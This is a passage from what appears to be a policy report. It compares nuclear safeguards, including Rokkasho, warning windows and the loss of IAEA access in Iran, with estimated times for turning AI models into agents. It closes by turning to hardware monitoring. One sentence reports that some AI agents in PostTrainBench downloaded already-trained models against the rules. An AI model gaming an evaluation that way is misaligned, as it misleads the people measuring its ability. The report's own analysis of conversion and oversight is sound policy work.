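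Accountancy did at least reveal the leak when several safety instruments had failed. The plutonium never left the building, so radiation detectors at the exits could not have detected the loss. But the loss was many times larger than one SQ, and nobody was trying to hide it. Lyman found no indication that inspectors from Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had noticed it sooner, although they had the same one-month goal as the IAEA.

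### Rokkasho and the case for several kinds of evidence

The strongest reply to Miller is that inspectors can use other methods besides accountancy. Rokkasho has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, compared with about 100 tonnes at the Tokai reprocessing plant. The IAEA began working on Rokkasho's safeguards in 1987, long before the plant was built, and more than 50 experts from governments, laboratories and industry advised on safeguards for large reprocessing plants between 1988 and 1992.

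Ehinger and Johnson accept Miller's main point. They write that people working on the project always recognised that the available measurements could not statistically detect the diversion of one SQ at a plant of this size. The IAEA therefore added other ways to check that the operator was running the plant as declared:

- **More frequent accounting.** Inspectors check the material inside the plant about every 10 days, and the operator has to be able to declare its inventory almost immediately.
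- **Process monitoring.** Instruments follow the level and density of liquid in the tanks. Software checks whether the amount that leaves one tank matches the amount that reaches the next, and compares each operation with its usual pattern.
- **Cameras, seals and radiation detectors.** The plant has about 70 camera systems and more than 50 systems for measuring or monitoring material. In the section that makes mixed-oxide powder, 142 neutron detectors track plutonium through the gloveboxes.
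- **Inspectors and a laboratory on site.** Inspectors can take samples and visit important points at short notice. They can also analyse samples without sending them to Austria.

Process monitoring can reveal a diversion that accountancy would miss. A transfer to the wrong tank, or at an unexpected time, may stand out even if it involves too little plutonium to affect MUF noticeably. To hide it, an operator would have to make the accounts, tank readings, radiation data and camera footage all agree.

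Some of the equipment is also very accurate, and during commissioning the instruments in the 12 most important tanks measured volume to within 0.05%. Inspectors may not be able to measure the plutonium itself as accurately, because they also need to know its concentration in the liquid. Commissioning also uncovered a flaw in the tank where the plant first measures dissolved fuel. Air collected under sheaths around the measuring tubes and distorted the pressure readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great expense. If no one had noticed, the flaw could have biased the plant's measurements of incoming plutonium for years, however often the plant balanced its material accounts.

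The extra measures also have weaknesses. Most of the monitoring systems originally had little protection against falsified data, and adding it later was expensive. Reviewing the camera footage takes inspectors a lot of time, even with software. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that well-trained inspectors inside the plant were the most valuable safeguard, although the plant's remote location led the IAEA to rely heavily on automatic equipment.

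It is hard to say how much all this improves the chance of detection. Suppose that monitoring had an independent 50% chance of revealing a removal, and that yearly accountancy had the 6% chance calculated earlier. Together they would give

1 − (0.94 × 0.5) = 53%

Almost all of that comes from the assumed 50%, which is the hardest part to estimate. Ehinger and Johnson describe Rokkasho's equipment in detail but give no overall detection probability.

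Lyman noted in 2005 that he had seen no report claiming that the plant's safeguards could meet the IAEA's goals, and private communications gave him the impression that the IAEA itself was not convinced. He also objected that the IAEA had to share its laboratory with the operator, though Ehinger and Johnson say the laboratory was shared with Japan's state inspectors. His broader concern is that the system depends on cooperation. Its designers called open cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator the most important factor in its success, but safeguards matter most in a state that has stopped cooperating. A sudden refusal to cooperate would be a warning, so the harder case is a state that appears to cooperate while it cheats.

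Rokkasho's safeguards are still untested in regular commercial operation. The plant was unfinished in September 2026 after repeated delays, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Commissioning has tested many of the instruments, but not whether inspectors could find 8 kg missing from a year's flow of 8,000 kg.

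## Whether detection leaves time to act: the warning dispute and Iran

Suppose that inspectors at a plant like Rokkasho notice the loss of 8 kg of plutonium on the very day it happens. Someone still has to persuade or force the government to return it before it ends up in a bomb. The time available for this is the warning window, which runs from the detection of a violation to its completion:

warning window = conversion time − time taken to notice

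The IAEA's conversion times and timeliness goals give these windows for one SQ:

| Diverted material | Noticed the same day | Noticed when the timeliness goal runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7 to 10 days left | 20 to 23 days too late |
| Compounds and fresh MOX | 1 to 3 weeks left | 9 to 23 days too late |
| Spent fuel | 1 to 3 months left | Up to 2 months too late |
| LEU | 3 to 12 months left | Up to 9 months too late |

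More frequent visits and better instruments can bring the result closer to the middle column, but no inspection of the material itself can improve on that column if the state has prepared everything else in advance.

### From an alarm to a response

*Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) distinguishes the technical part of the process from the political part. The IAEA's staff assess whether a state is meeting its obligations and report to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member governments then decide whether the state is in non-compliance. If they find non-compliance, the IAEA's Statute requires them to report it to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions on behalf of the UN.

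Confirming an alarm can take longer than making a weapon's components. Explaining an accounting discrepancy took a month at Thorp and more than two years at Tokai's fuel plant. A missing fuel assembly would be easier to confirm, but a government could still blame a clerical error and ask for time to search.

The Board normally meets in March, June, September and November, so a report that just misses the November meeting could wait more than three months. But the IAEA can move faster in an emergency. When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear plants on 13 June 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi informed both the Board and the Security Council the same day.

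The Council may then take months to act. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes the Council's response after the Board reported Iran in 2006 over an investigation into undeclared activities. The Board sent its report to the Council in February. In July the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions, the first in December. Iran continued to enrich uranium.

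A state with plutonium metal could finish its weapon components in a tenth of the time between that order and the sanctions. If a state diverted LEU, there might be enough time for a referral, but probably not for sanctions to change the government's mind.

### Why Cochran wanted to ban the material

In his 2005 paper, Cochran argued that the one-month goal was longer than any conservative estimate of conversion time, yet shorter than the time diplomacy would need. He doubted that the IAEA's staff could even write their report, and the Board pass it to the Security Council, before a state had finished converting the material. His first complaint concerns the time taken to notice a diversion, and his second concerns the time needed to respond. Weekly inspections would reveal a diversion sooner, but they would not lengthen the time a state needs for conversion.

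Cochran recommended shorter detection goals, set at the lower end of each conversion time, but his main remedy was to keep the most dangerous material away from states without nuclear weapons. They would not be allowed to hold as much as one SQ of unirradiated plutonium or HEU in any form, or to run enrichment plants or reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger. He also wanted them to stop smaller reprocessing work, because it trains specialists and provides shielded laboratories that could be used to separate plutonium. They could still run power reactors on imported LEU fuel.

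Jones (2014), in *Preventing Iranian Nuclear Weapons*, proposed much the same ban. He argued that governments need "at least many months" to respond and that some materials are therefore impossible to safeguard. His extreme example is a country that makes large spheres of plutonium or HEU metal, supposedly for physics experiments. If the rest of the bomb were ready, the country could insert a sphere within hours. Applying the same reasoning to enrichment, Jones calculated that a plant with the equivalent of 100,000 of Iran's basic centrifuges, enough to fuel one power reactor, could produce HEU for a weapon in two weeks.

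NPEC also published Jones's paper, so he and Cochran are not entirely independent sources. But the arithmetic behind their argument comes largely from the IAEA's own conversion times, and it is hard to fault for separated plutonium and HEU. The ban they propose would lengthen most warning times, but some would remain too short because countries with power reactors would still have spent fuel. The IAEA estimates that converting spent fuel takes one to three months, which falls short of "many months", and a state with a secret reprocessing plant might need only a few weeks.

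### "Timely warning" in American law

The United States had already written a similar standard into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Countries that use American reactor fuel generally need US consent before they reprocess it. Under the Act, US officials must judge whether reprocessing would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. In that judgment, they must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion well before the state could turn the material into a nuclear explosive.

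This is a stricter test than the IAEA's one-month goal, which inspectors can meet even after a state has finished its components. Once a state has separated its plutonium, it is hard to see how any inspection schedule could give such a warning.

Yet the Act leaves the judgement to officials, who must treat warning as the foremost consideration but can weigh others. In 1988 the United States agreed to let Japan reprocess American-supplied fuel for decades without seeking approval each time. Separated plutonium takes no longer to convert in Japan than anywhere else, so the agreement seems to rest more on trust in Japan than on confidence in inspections.

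### What safeguards can do without a long window

Cochran's ban would conflict with how many governments understand the NPT. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. It does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments disagree about whether the right includes them. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all have enrichment plants, which they would have to give up while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states kept theirs.

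Jones used the point about equal treatment to argue that the ban should cover every non-weapon state. If Iran could enrich uranium after breaking its safeguards agreement, he reasoned, no one could fairly refuse the same technology to a country that had kept to its own. A ban that broad would end discrimination among non-weapon states but not the division between states with and without nuclear weapons, and it would still need the consent of the countries losing their plants.

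Safeguards may also deter diversion even when detection would come too late to stop it, if governments expect to be caught. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, observe that no country has diverted material from inspected sites and raced to build a bomb. They think the probable reasons are the risks of being discovered before succeeding, becoming an international outcast and having the plants involved attacked. A country caught late would still face some of these risks.

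The record fits this explanation, but it also fits a less reassuring one, in which governments that want a bomb choose another route. Lincy and Milhollin themselves warned that Iran could make weapons at secret sites. They estimated that 3,000 of its IR-6 centrifuges, in a space about twice the size of an ice hockey rink, could enrich natural uranium into enough HEU for one weapon in two and a half months.

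Iraq nearly provided a counterexample. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to build one bomb from the safeguarded HEU fuel of two research reactors. According to the IAEA's later account, Iraq planned to extract the uranium between inspections, which took place about twice a year. Inspectors found the fuel still in place in November 1990. Air attacks ended the work in January 1991, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. They learned about the plan only in 1995, after the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes defected.

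Fear of discovery evidently did not deter Iraq. Iraq already faced an embargo and a probable war, so being caught would have added little to its troubles. Deterrence is likely to be weakest when a government thinks it will be punished anyway.

Intelligence agencies, satellites and defectors can also provide warning by revealing preparations before a state diverts any material, which gives governments longer to act than the conversion time. Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow became public in 2009, well before Iran used it to produce 60% uranium. But no one outside Iraq appears to have discovered its crash programme in time, so governments cannot count on early warning from these sources.

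### Iran's stockpile in significant quantities

Iran's case began with a loss of access, not with a discovery that material was missing. As of 13 June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about nine tonnes of enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas:

| Enrichment, up to | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | SQs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |
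| 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 as LEU, 1.5 as HEU |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |

The amounts of uranium-235 are upper limits because the IAEA reports each batch as enriched "up to" a given level. For the most enriched material, the calculation is

440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 SQs

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this material and estimated the rest. Grossi gave a similar figure in an interview, saying the stock could be enough for up to 10 bombs if Iran decided to build them. He added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

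Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes over 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Lincy and Milhollin estimated that Iran needed only another 96 SWU to make 20 kg of 90% uranium, which they considered enough for one weapon. Iran's two main plants could together do about 130 SWU a day, so the enrichment would in theory take less than a day. Converting the product into metal components would take another one to three weeks.

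That was two days before the attacks, which destroyed or badly damaged the known plants. But finishing the enrichment would not require a large one. By the same estimates, a single group of 174 IR-2m centrifuges could do the remaining work for one weapon in about 50 days:

96 SWU ÷ (174 × 4 SWU a year) ≈ 0.14 years

The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and cannot say how many machines Iran has.

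It is also unclear how much of the 60% uranium survived. Radio Farda (2026), in a Persian-language news report, gave the IAEA's view that more than 200 kg remained, stored in tunnels at Isfahan and at Natanz. That would still be about 4.8 SQs.

### Seventeen months without access

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully on undeclared material and activities. Alvira stresses that this finding did not establish that Iran had a secret weapons programme, and that "non-compliance" has no agreed definition beyond a breach of obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution.

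The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 13 June, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had written to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material. Without inspectors, the IAEA could not tell whether Iran had moved the uranium, or whether any move was meant to protect the material or divert it.

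On 2 July, a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In its letter of 30 July, 47 days after the attacks began, the IAEA reminded Iran that the timeliness goal for one SQ of HEU was one month and that verification was overdue. The goal was useful because it let the IAEA call the inspection late without having to show that anything was missing, but it gave inspectors no way to gain access.

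Negotiations led to a partial return of inspectors. On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo setting out procedures for inspections at all of Iran's declared plants. On 20 November, the Board asked for detailed reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged plant that held nuclear material but none of the bombed ones, and Iran had not sent the required report on the material at the bombed plants.

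In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, so the IAEA asked for an inspection, but Iran refused.

On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again. Inspections stopped, and by early June the IAEA had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Later that month, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The fighting resumed within weeks.

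On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes it as the first such referral in 20 years. The formal basis was the older dispute over uranium traces at undeclared sites, though the Board also raised the lack of access to declared material. The referral imposed no sanctions, and Russia and China can veto new ones.

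The referral came 454 days after the finding of non-compliance, and the delay was largely deliberate. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors of the resolution listed five Board meetings, starting with the one that made the finding, at which members had held back to give Iran more time. The delay shows that governments may use warning time to negotiate even when they agree that the matter is urgent, though the Board could presumably move much faster after a clear diversion.

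A response that governments had arranged in advance was much quicker. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could start a 30-day process to restore earlier UN sanctions, and no single veto could block it. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China do not accept them as valid. The process was fast enough to matter when governments have months to act, but it did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites either.

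On 13 November 2026, 17 months after the first attack, the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the HEU, which under its own goal it should have been checking every month. Inspectors had never seen the new Isfahan enrichment plant, which Iran declared the day before the first attack. They had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day of the attack. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board meeting six days after the IAEA's report.

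### Iran's reasons

Iran denies that it is refusing to meet its obligations. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador Najafi (2026) told the Board that safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible". He pointed out that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances. He added that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even "one gram".

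Iran has also raised concerns about the confidentiality of inspections. In November 2026 it objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran said it would resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed.

Farrey (2026) replied on behalf of the four Western governments, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, that the IAEA saw no current technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out. Grossi had already told Iran that it could not make its cooperation depend on the removal of perceived threats.

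Iran's safety argument is reasonable during an attack. It is weaker for the months between the two wars, when inspectors visited undamaged plants, and it does not explain why Iran sent no written report on its uranium. Iran might have withheld the report because it feared another attack, since a leak could reveal the location of the HEU to its enemies. But a government hiding material for a bomb would also have reason to withhold such a report, and the two cases look alike from outside.

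The IAEA's lack of access is therefore an ambiguous warning. Iran correctly says that no one has proved a diversion, and the IAEA correctly says that it cannot rule one out. If inspectors return, they will have to rebuild an inventory from damaged buildings and blocked tunnels. One SQ is about 42 kg of uranium at 60% enrichment, so they would need to account for more than 90% of the original 440.9 kg to rule out the loss of enough for a bomb.

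## How long it takes to turn an AI tool into an agent

The IAEA could tell Iran that an inspection was overdue because it had already estimated how quickly a state could turn HEU into bomb components. There is no official estimate of how quickly someone could turn an AI tool into an agent. But researchers often turn ordinary AI models into agents and publish the details, which are enough to make a rough table of AI conversion times modelled on the nuclear one.

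The estimates below apply the IAEA's assumptions to AI, so they suppose that the holder already has the model, the chips and the software, and has practised the method on another model. Conversion time starts when the holder begins work on the permitted tool. It is less obvious when it should end, because an agent has no equivalent of a finished metal component.

Researchers often test agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. Human reviewers checked that each problem is clear and solvable, according to SWE-bench. The agent reads a bug report, finds the relevant code and changes it. It succeeds if the project's tests then pass. For the estimates here, conversion ends when the system can solve about 40% of these problems without help. That score was strong for an open model in mid-2025 but is modest now.

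### Adding a control loop

The shortest route starts with a general language model that its developer has trained to use software tools but offers only for answering questions. The model can already write suitable commands and interpret the results, but it lacks a program to run the commands.

That program is a control loop that does not change the model. It sends the model a task and requests a command, runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. It repeats these steps until the model outputs a signal that the task is finished.

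The loop that turns a model into an agent can be very short. *mini-swe-agent*, by a team from Princeton and Stanford, has about 100 lines of code for the agent itself and a little more to run it. Its only tool is the computer's command line, and it works with any language model. With this loop, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In a tutorial for beginners, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues build a first working version in about 60 lines. The conversion requires no training, so it adds no training FLOP (arithmetic operations). Someone who holds a model and has the program ready could finish the conversion in minutes.

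In *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026), models used about 64 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) per task when working as agents as when answering once. The extra tokens are used in running an agent, not in making one.

The loop brings out whatever ability the model already has. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists results for several models in the same simple loop:

| Model | Share of SWE-bench Verified solved |
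|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 58.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9.0% |

A model can also be good at answering questions but poor at carrying out tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's early reasoning models a slightly different loop when testing them for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), because the models seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback from their environment.

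A better loop can make up for some of this. Dettmers (2026), a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, describes working with a small model that solved almost nothing on SWE-bench in 2024. It kept miscopying function names, so he made the loop search for the closest existing name, and the score rose to 7%. Making sure every command had its closing tag brought it to 14%, and further repairs brought it to 24%. The work apparently took about three months, but a holder who had done it in advance could reuse the improved loop immediately.

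### Fine-tuning on recorded work

A model without training in multi-step work may need more than a loop. Its holder can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. These are recordings of an agent at work, usually a stronger one, with each command and its result. The model learns from them to produce the next command.

Published accounts do not always report how much computing they used, but a standard approximation gives the amount from the size of the model and the data:

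training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Where an account gives chip time instead, the conversion needs two assumptions: that an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and that training achieves 40% of this:

3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour

The most striking claim is that very few recordings are enough. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on just 78 recordings with an average length of 42,400 tokens. Its score on AgencyBench, a test of long programming and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. One pass through the data took at most

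6 × 355 billion × 78 × 42,400 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

or about five H100-hours. The true figure is lower, because GLM-4.5 uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the total also depends on the number of passes.

This is weak evidence that 78 examples can create an agent, because GLM-4.5's developers had already built it for agent work. AgencyBench also has only ten tasks, and one of them, building a Gomoku board game in stages, closely resembles the query that Xiao and colleagues use to illustrate their approach. On the seven other benchmarks they report, the simple average rose only from 42.1% to 45.6%. A small set of recordings does not always help. When they fine-tuned the same model on 260 recordings from another source, its AgencyBench score fell to 29.2%.

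Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, started with a less capable model, the open Qwen 3-32B, which solved 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified. After fine-tuning on 16,000 recordings, it solved 46.6%. They put the training cost at $0.056 per recording and the price of an H100 at $2 an hour, which gives

16,000 × $0.056 ÷ $2 ≈ 448 H100-hours, or about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

On 32 H100s, this training would take 14 hours. The other method gives up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for three passes through recordings of up to 32,768 tokens. The two results differ by a factor of two, which is close enough for a table that only distinguishes hours, days and weeks. Training on 400 recordings took much less compute, about 11 H100-hours, and raised the score by a smaller amount, to 33.5%.

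Making the recordings took more than twice as much chip time as training on them. But the holder could make them beforehand, or download some of the more than 200,000 that Shen and colleagues released.

A larger data set can convert a model that starts out much weaker. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, used 313,000 recordings to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model that solved 9.0% in the simple loop. The resulting agent solved 62.2%, although in a more elaborate loop, so fine-tuning may not account for all of the difference. They made most of the recordings without running any of the projects' code, which removed one of the most laborious parts of the preparation. Assuming an average of 30,000 tokens per recording and three passes, the training took

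6 × 32 billion × 313,000 × 30,000 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about 3,800 H100-hours, or two and a half days on 64 H100s.

Other runs also show that fine-tuning doesn't need a large data centre. *SWE-Next* (2026) describes fine-tuning agents on eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), fine-tuning raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate from 11.1% to 33.3% on programming tasks that involve looking at a screen. If none of the 7,204 training samples exceeded 16,384 tokens, that run took at most 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 13 H100-hours.

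The holder may not even need an expert. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents one H100 chip and ten hours to improve small language models by any training method they chose. The base models wrote correct function calls (precisely formatted requests to other programs) 1.5% of the time. Including a few examples in the prompt raised this to 1.7%, but training by the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, raised it to an average of 75.9%. Each run used at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and about $30 of chip time.

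An agent must do more than make a single correct function call, and the agents did less well across all seven of the study's benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the weighted average from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions trained by the models' own developers. The gap is closing, however, as the newer Claude Opus 4.8 reached 32.9% under the same limits in *TrainExplorer* (2026).

### Learning by trial and error

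Fine-tuning on recordings requires someone else's agent to copy, and the fine-tuned model rarely becomes much better than that agent. A holder with no suitable agent to copy can use reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts tasks in a practice environment, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

The best-documented example is Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which also started from Qwen3-32B. The model practised on 4,500 programming problems and earned a reward of 1 if its solution passed the tests and 0 if it did not. After 200 rounds of training, its score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%. With 16 attempts at each problem and software to choose the best one, it reached 59%. The run occupied 64 H100s for six days:

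64 × 6 × 24 = 9,216 H100-hours, or about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

This is probably too high, because chips usually work less efficiently while a model is generating attempts. Shen and colleagues cite a similar project, SkyRL-Agent, which reached 39.4% from the same base model using 4,601 H100-hours, or about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of ordinary computing. Each round of DeepSWE's training ran 512 isolated copies of software projects at once, and early versions of the system overloaded the software that managed these copies. The team had to spread the work over a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores. Under the IAEA's assumptions, the holder would already have built this infrastructure.

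Extra chips would not shorten the work in proportion, because each round of training depends on the one before. DeepSWE's rounds took about 43 minutes on average. The system allowed up to 20 minutes to generate an attempt and five minutes to test it. If every round had to wait for an attempt that used the full time, 200 rounds would take

200 × 25 minutes ≈ 3.5 days

however many chips the holder had. Faster chips or shorter tasks would reduce this.

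The method also requires some initial ability, because a model that always fails never earns a reward to learn from. This is one reason recent projects often combine the two methods. In *OriGent* (2026), an agent for designing computer hardware first learned from 8,447 recordings and then practised with rewards. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified with the same combination, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

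### Narrow systems

A protein-structure predictor calculates a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It cannot read instructions or write commands, so a control loop could not make it an agent, and it has no general ability for fine-tuning to build on. The holder could connect it to a general model that uses it as a tool, but then the general model would be the agent.

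Converting such a predictor directly would make little sense, but talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on English texts published before 1931, gives some idea of the difficulty. It can pick up a little programming from examples. In one test in *Introducing talkie*, it solved a decoding problem by changing a plus sign to a minus in the matching encoding function. But after fine-tuning on 100,000 recordings of an agent at work, it solved only 4.48% of a version of SWE-bench Verified, according to *talkie-1930-coder*.

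Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* reports that a model with the same design, trained on modern web pages, reached only 5.75% after similar fine-tuning, so the old texts were not the main obstacle. Both started from a weak general model, and many recordings could not make up for that. A protein predictor is even further from being an agent because it does not handle language.

The holder of a narrow system would therefore have to obtain a general model or train one from scratch. talkie-lm gives 260 billion tokens as the training data for talkie-1930, which implies

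6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

This is more than DeepSWE's whole reinforcement learning run, and it produced a model that was still far too weak. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, a scale typical of recent open models, would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4 million H100-hours. The time depends on the size of the data centre, much as enrichment time depends on the size of the plant:

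| H100s | Time to train the general model |
|---|---|
| 64 | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 5 to 6 months |
| 10,000 | 17 days |

### Estimated conversion times

The published runs compare as follows. Most of the figures are approximations from the calculations above, except for the scores and the chip time of the two reinforcement learning runs.

| Run | Method | H100-hours | FLOP | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
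| LIMI, one pass | 78 recordings | 5 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 45% to 74% (AgencyBench) |
| PostTrainBench, best agent | Chosen by an AI agent | 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5% to 76% (single function calls) |
| CUA-SWE | Fine-tuning | 13 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 11% to 33% (visual programming) |
| SERA | 16,000 recordings | 448 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 24% to 47% (SWE-bench Verified) |
| SWE-HERO | 313,000 recordings | 3,800 | 5 × 10²¹ | 9% to 62% (SWE-bench Verified) |
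| SkyRL-Agent | Reinforcement learning | 4,601 | 7 × 10²¹ | 24% to 39% (SWE-bench Verified) |
| DeepSWE | Reinforcement learning | 9,216 | 1.3 × 10²² | 23% to 42% (SWE-bench Verified) |

The conversion times below are this report's own estimates. They assume a fully prepared holder with 64 H100s and, like the IAEA's conversion times, give only orders of magnitude.

| Starting form | What the holder adds | Estimated conversion time |
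|---|---|---|
| General model already trained to use tools | Control loop | Minutes to hours |
| General model without this training, with recordings available | Fine-tuning and a control loop | Hours to days |
| General model that has to learn by trial and error | Reinforcement learning and a control loop | Days to weeks |
| Narrow system | A new general model | Years, or hours if the holder can download one |

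The estimate for reinforcement learning extends to weeks because a holder may need to repeat a failed run. The estimate for fine-tuning is the best supported because several teams have reached similar results with different data.

The most capable models also tend to be the quickest to turn into agents. Developers now commonly train general models to use tools, so a strong recent model probably needs only a loop to become an agent. Dettmers noticed this change when Qwen 3 came out in 2025. Open models could suddenly make mostly correct tool calls, and his elaborate repairs to the loop mattered much less.

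### Failed runs and weak agents

Published accounts usually describe only the run that worked, but Together AI also reported runs that didn't. It tried reinforcement learning on four models that it had first fine-tuned on recordings from Anthropic's Claude, and none improved after 100 rounds. If those rounds took as long as the successful run's, the four failures used 64 chips for about 12 days. Training on two other sets of practice problems gave only limited improvement. Dettmers began working on coding agents in August 2024 and released SERA in January 2026, after a break for illness and two abandoned approaches.

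Like the IAEA's estimates, the AI table leaves out this kind of preparation, so a newcomer would need longer.

Practising in advance may also help less with AI than with metalworking. Shen and colleagues tested SWE-smith, an existing training method that uses recordings of an agent repairing inserted bugs. It brought Qwen 2.5-32B to 32.6% but left Qwen 3-32B at about 25%, only a point above its starting score. A method that a holder had practised on one model could therefore fail on another. Results also vary between attempts with the same model. In PostTrainBench, function-calling scores averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of almost 18 percentage points across runs.

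Even the starting scores are uncertain. Qwen3-32B scored 23% on SWE-bench Verified in Together AI's first project, but the company's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the same model's score by 23 points to 59.4%, which implies a starting score of about 36%. The loop and the amount of text a model can consider at once both affect the score, so some of the apparent gain from conversion may come from better test conditions.

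An agent can score well on a benchmark and still be unreliable when it works on its own. SWE-bench problems come with a clear description and tests that define success, which few real projects have. If an agent completes 60% of such tasks and its failures are independent, it will finish a project made up of five of them in a row only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Shen and colleagues tested SERA only on SWE-bench Verified and found that small changes in the format of its commands could send it into unproductive loops. When they used it in a different control program, it sometimes tried to call a "submit" tool that did not exist there.

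The finished agent's capability depends heavily on the base model. The recordings used for SWE-HERO produced agents with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that solved 52.7%, 60.8% and 62.2% of the problems, respectively. LIMI's 78 recordings raised the smaller GLM-4.5-Air's score from 17.0% to 34.3%, still below the larger model's score before fine-tuning. A rule against agents would therefore have to specify how capable a system must be to count as one. A high threshold would exclude many of the quick conversions in the table, while a low one would cover a small model on a single workstation.

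Developers might try to build tools that resist conversion. Researchers have tried to make open models resist fine-tuning that restores dangerous knowledge, but preventing multi-step work is harder. Dettmers's small model failed largely because it could not copy names exactly or finish a command correctly, and people want both skills in an ordinary programming assistant. Removing them would make the tool less useful, and a holder could try to restore them with public recordings. A holder who wanted an agent could also download a model that someone else had already trained, as some of the AI agents in PostTrainBench did against the rules.

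## What monitoring of AI hardware can detect, and how soon

Some conversions need only a short program, and most of the others could be done on a few dozen chips in a few days. If those chips were in a declared data centre, inspectors could count them, measure their power use and ask for records, but if they were private hardware, inspectors would first have to find them.

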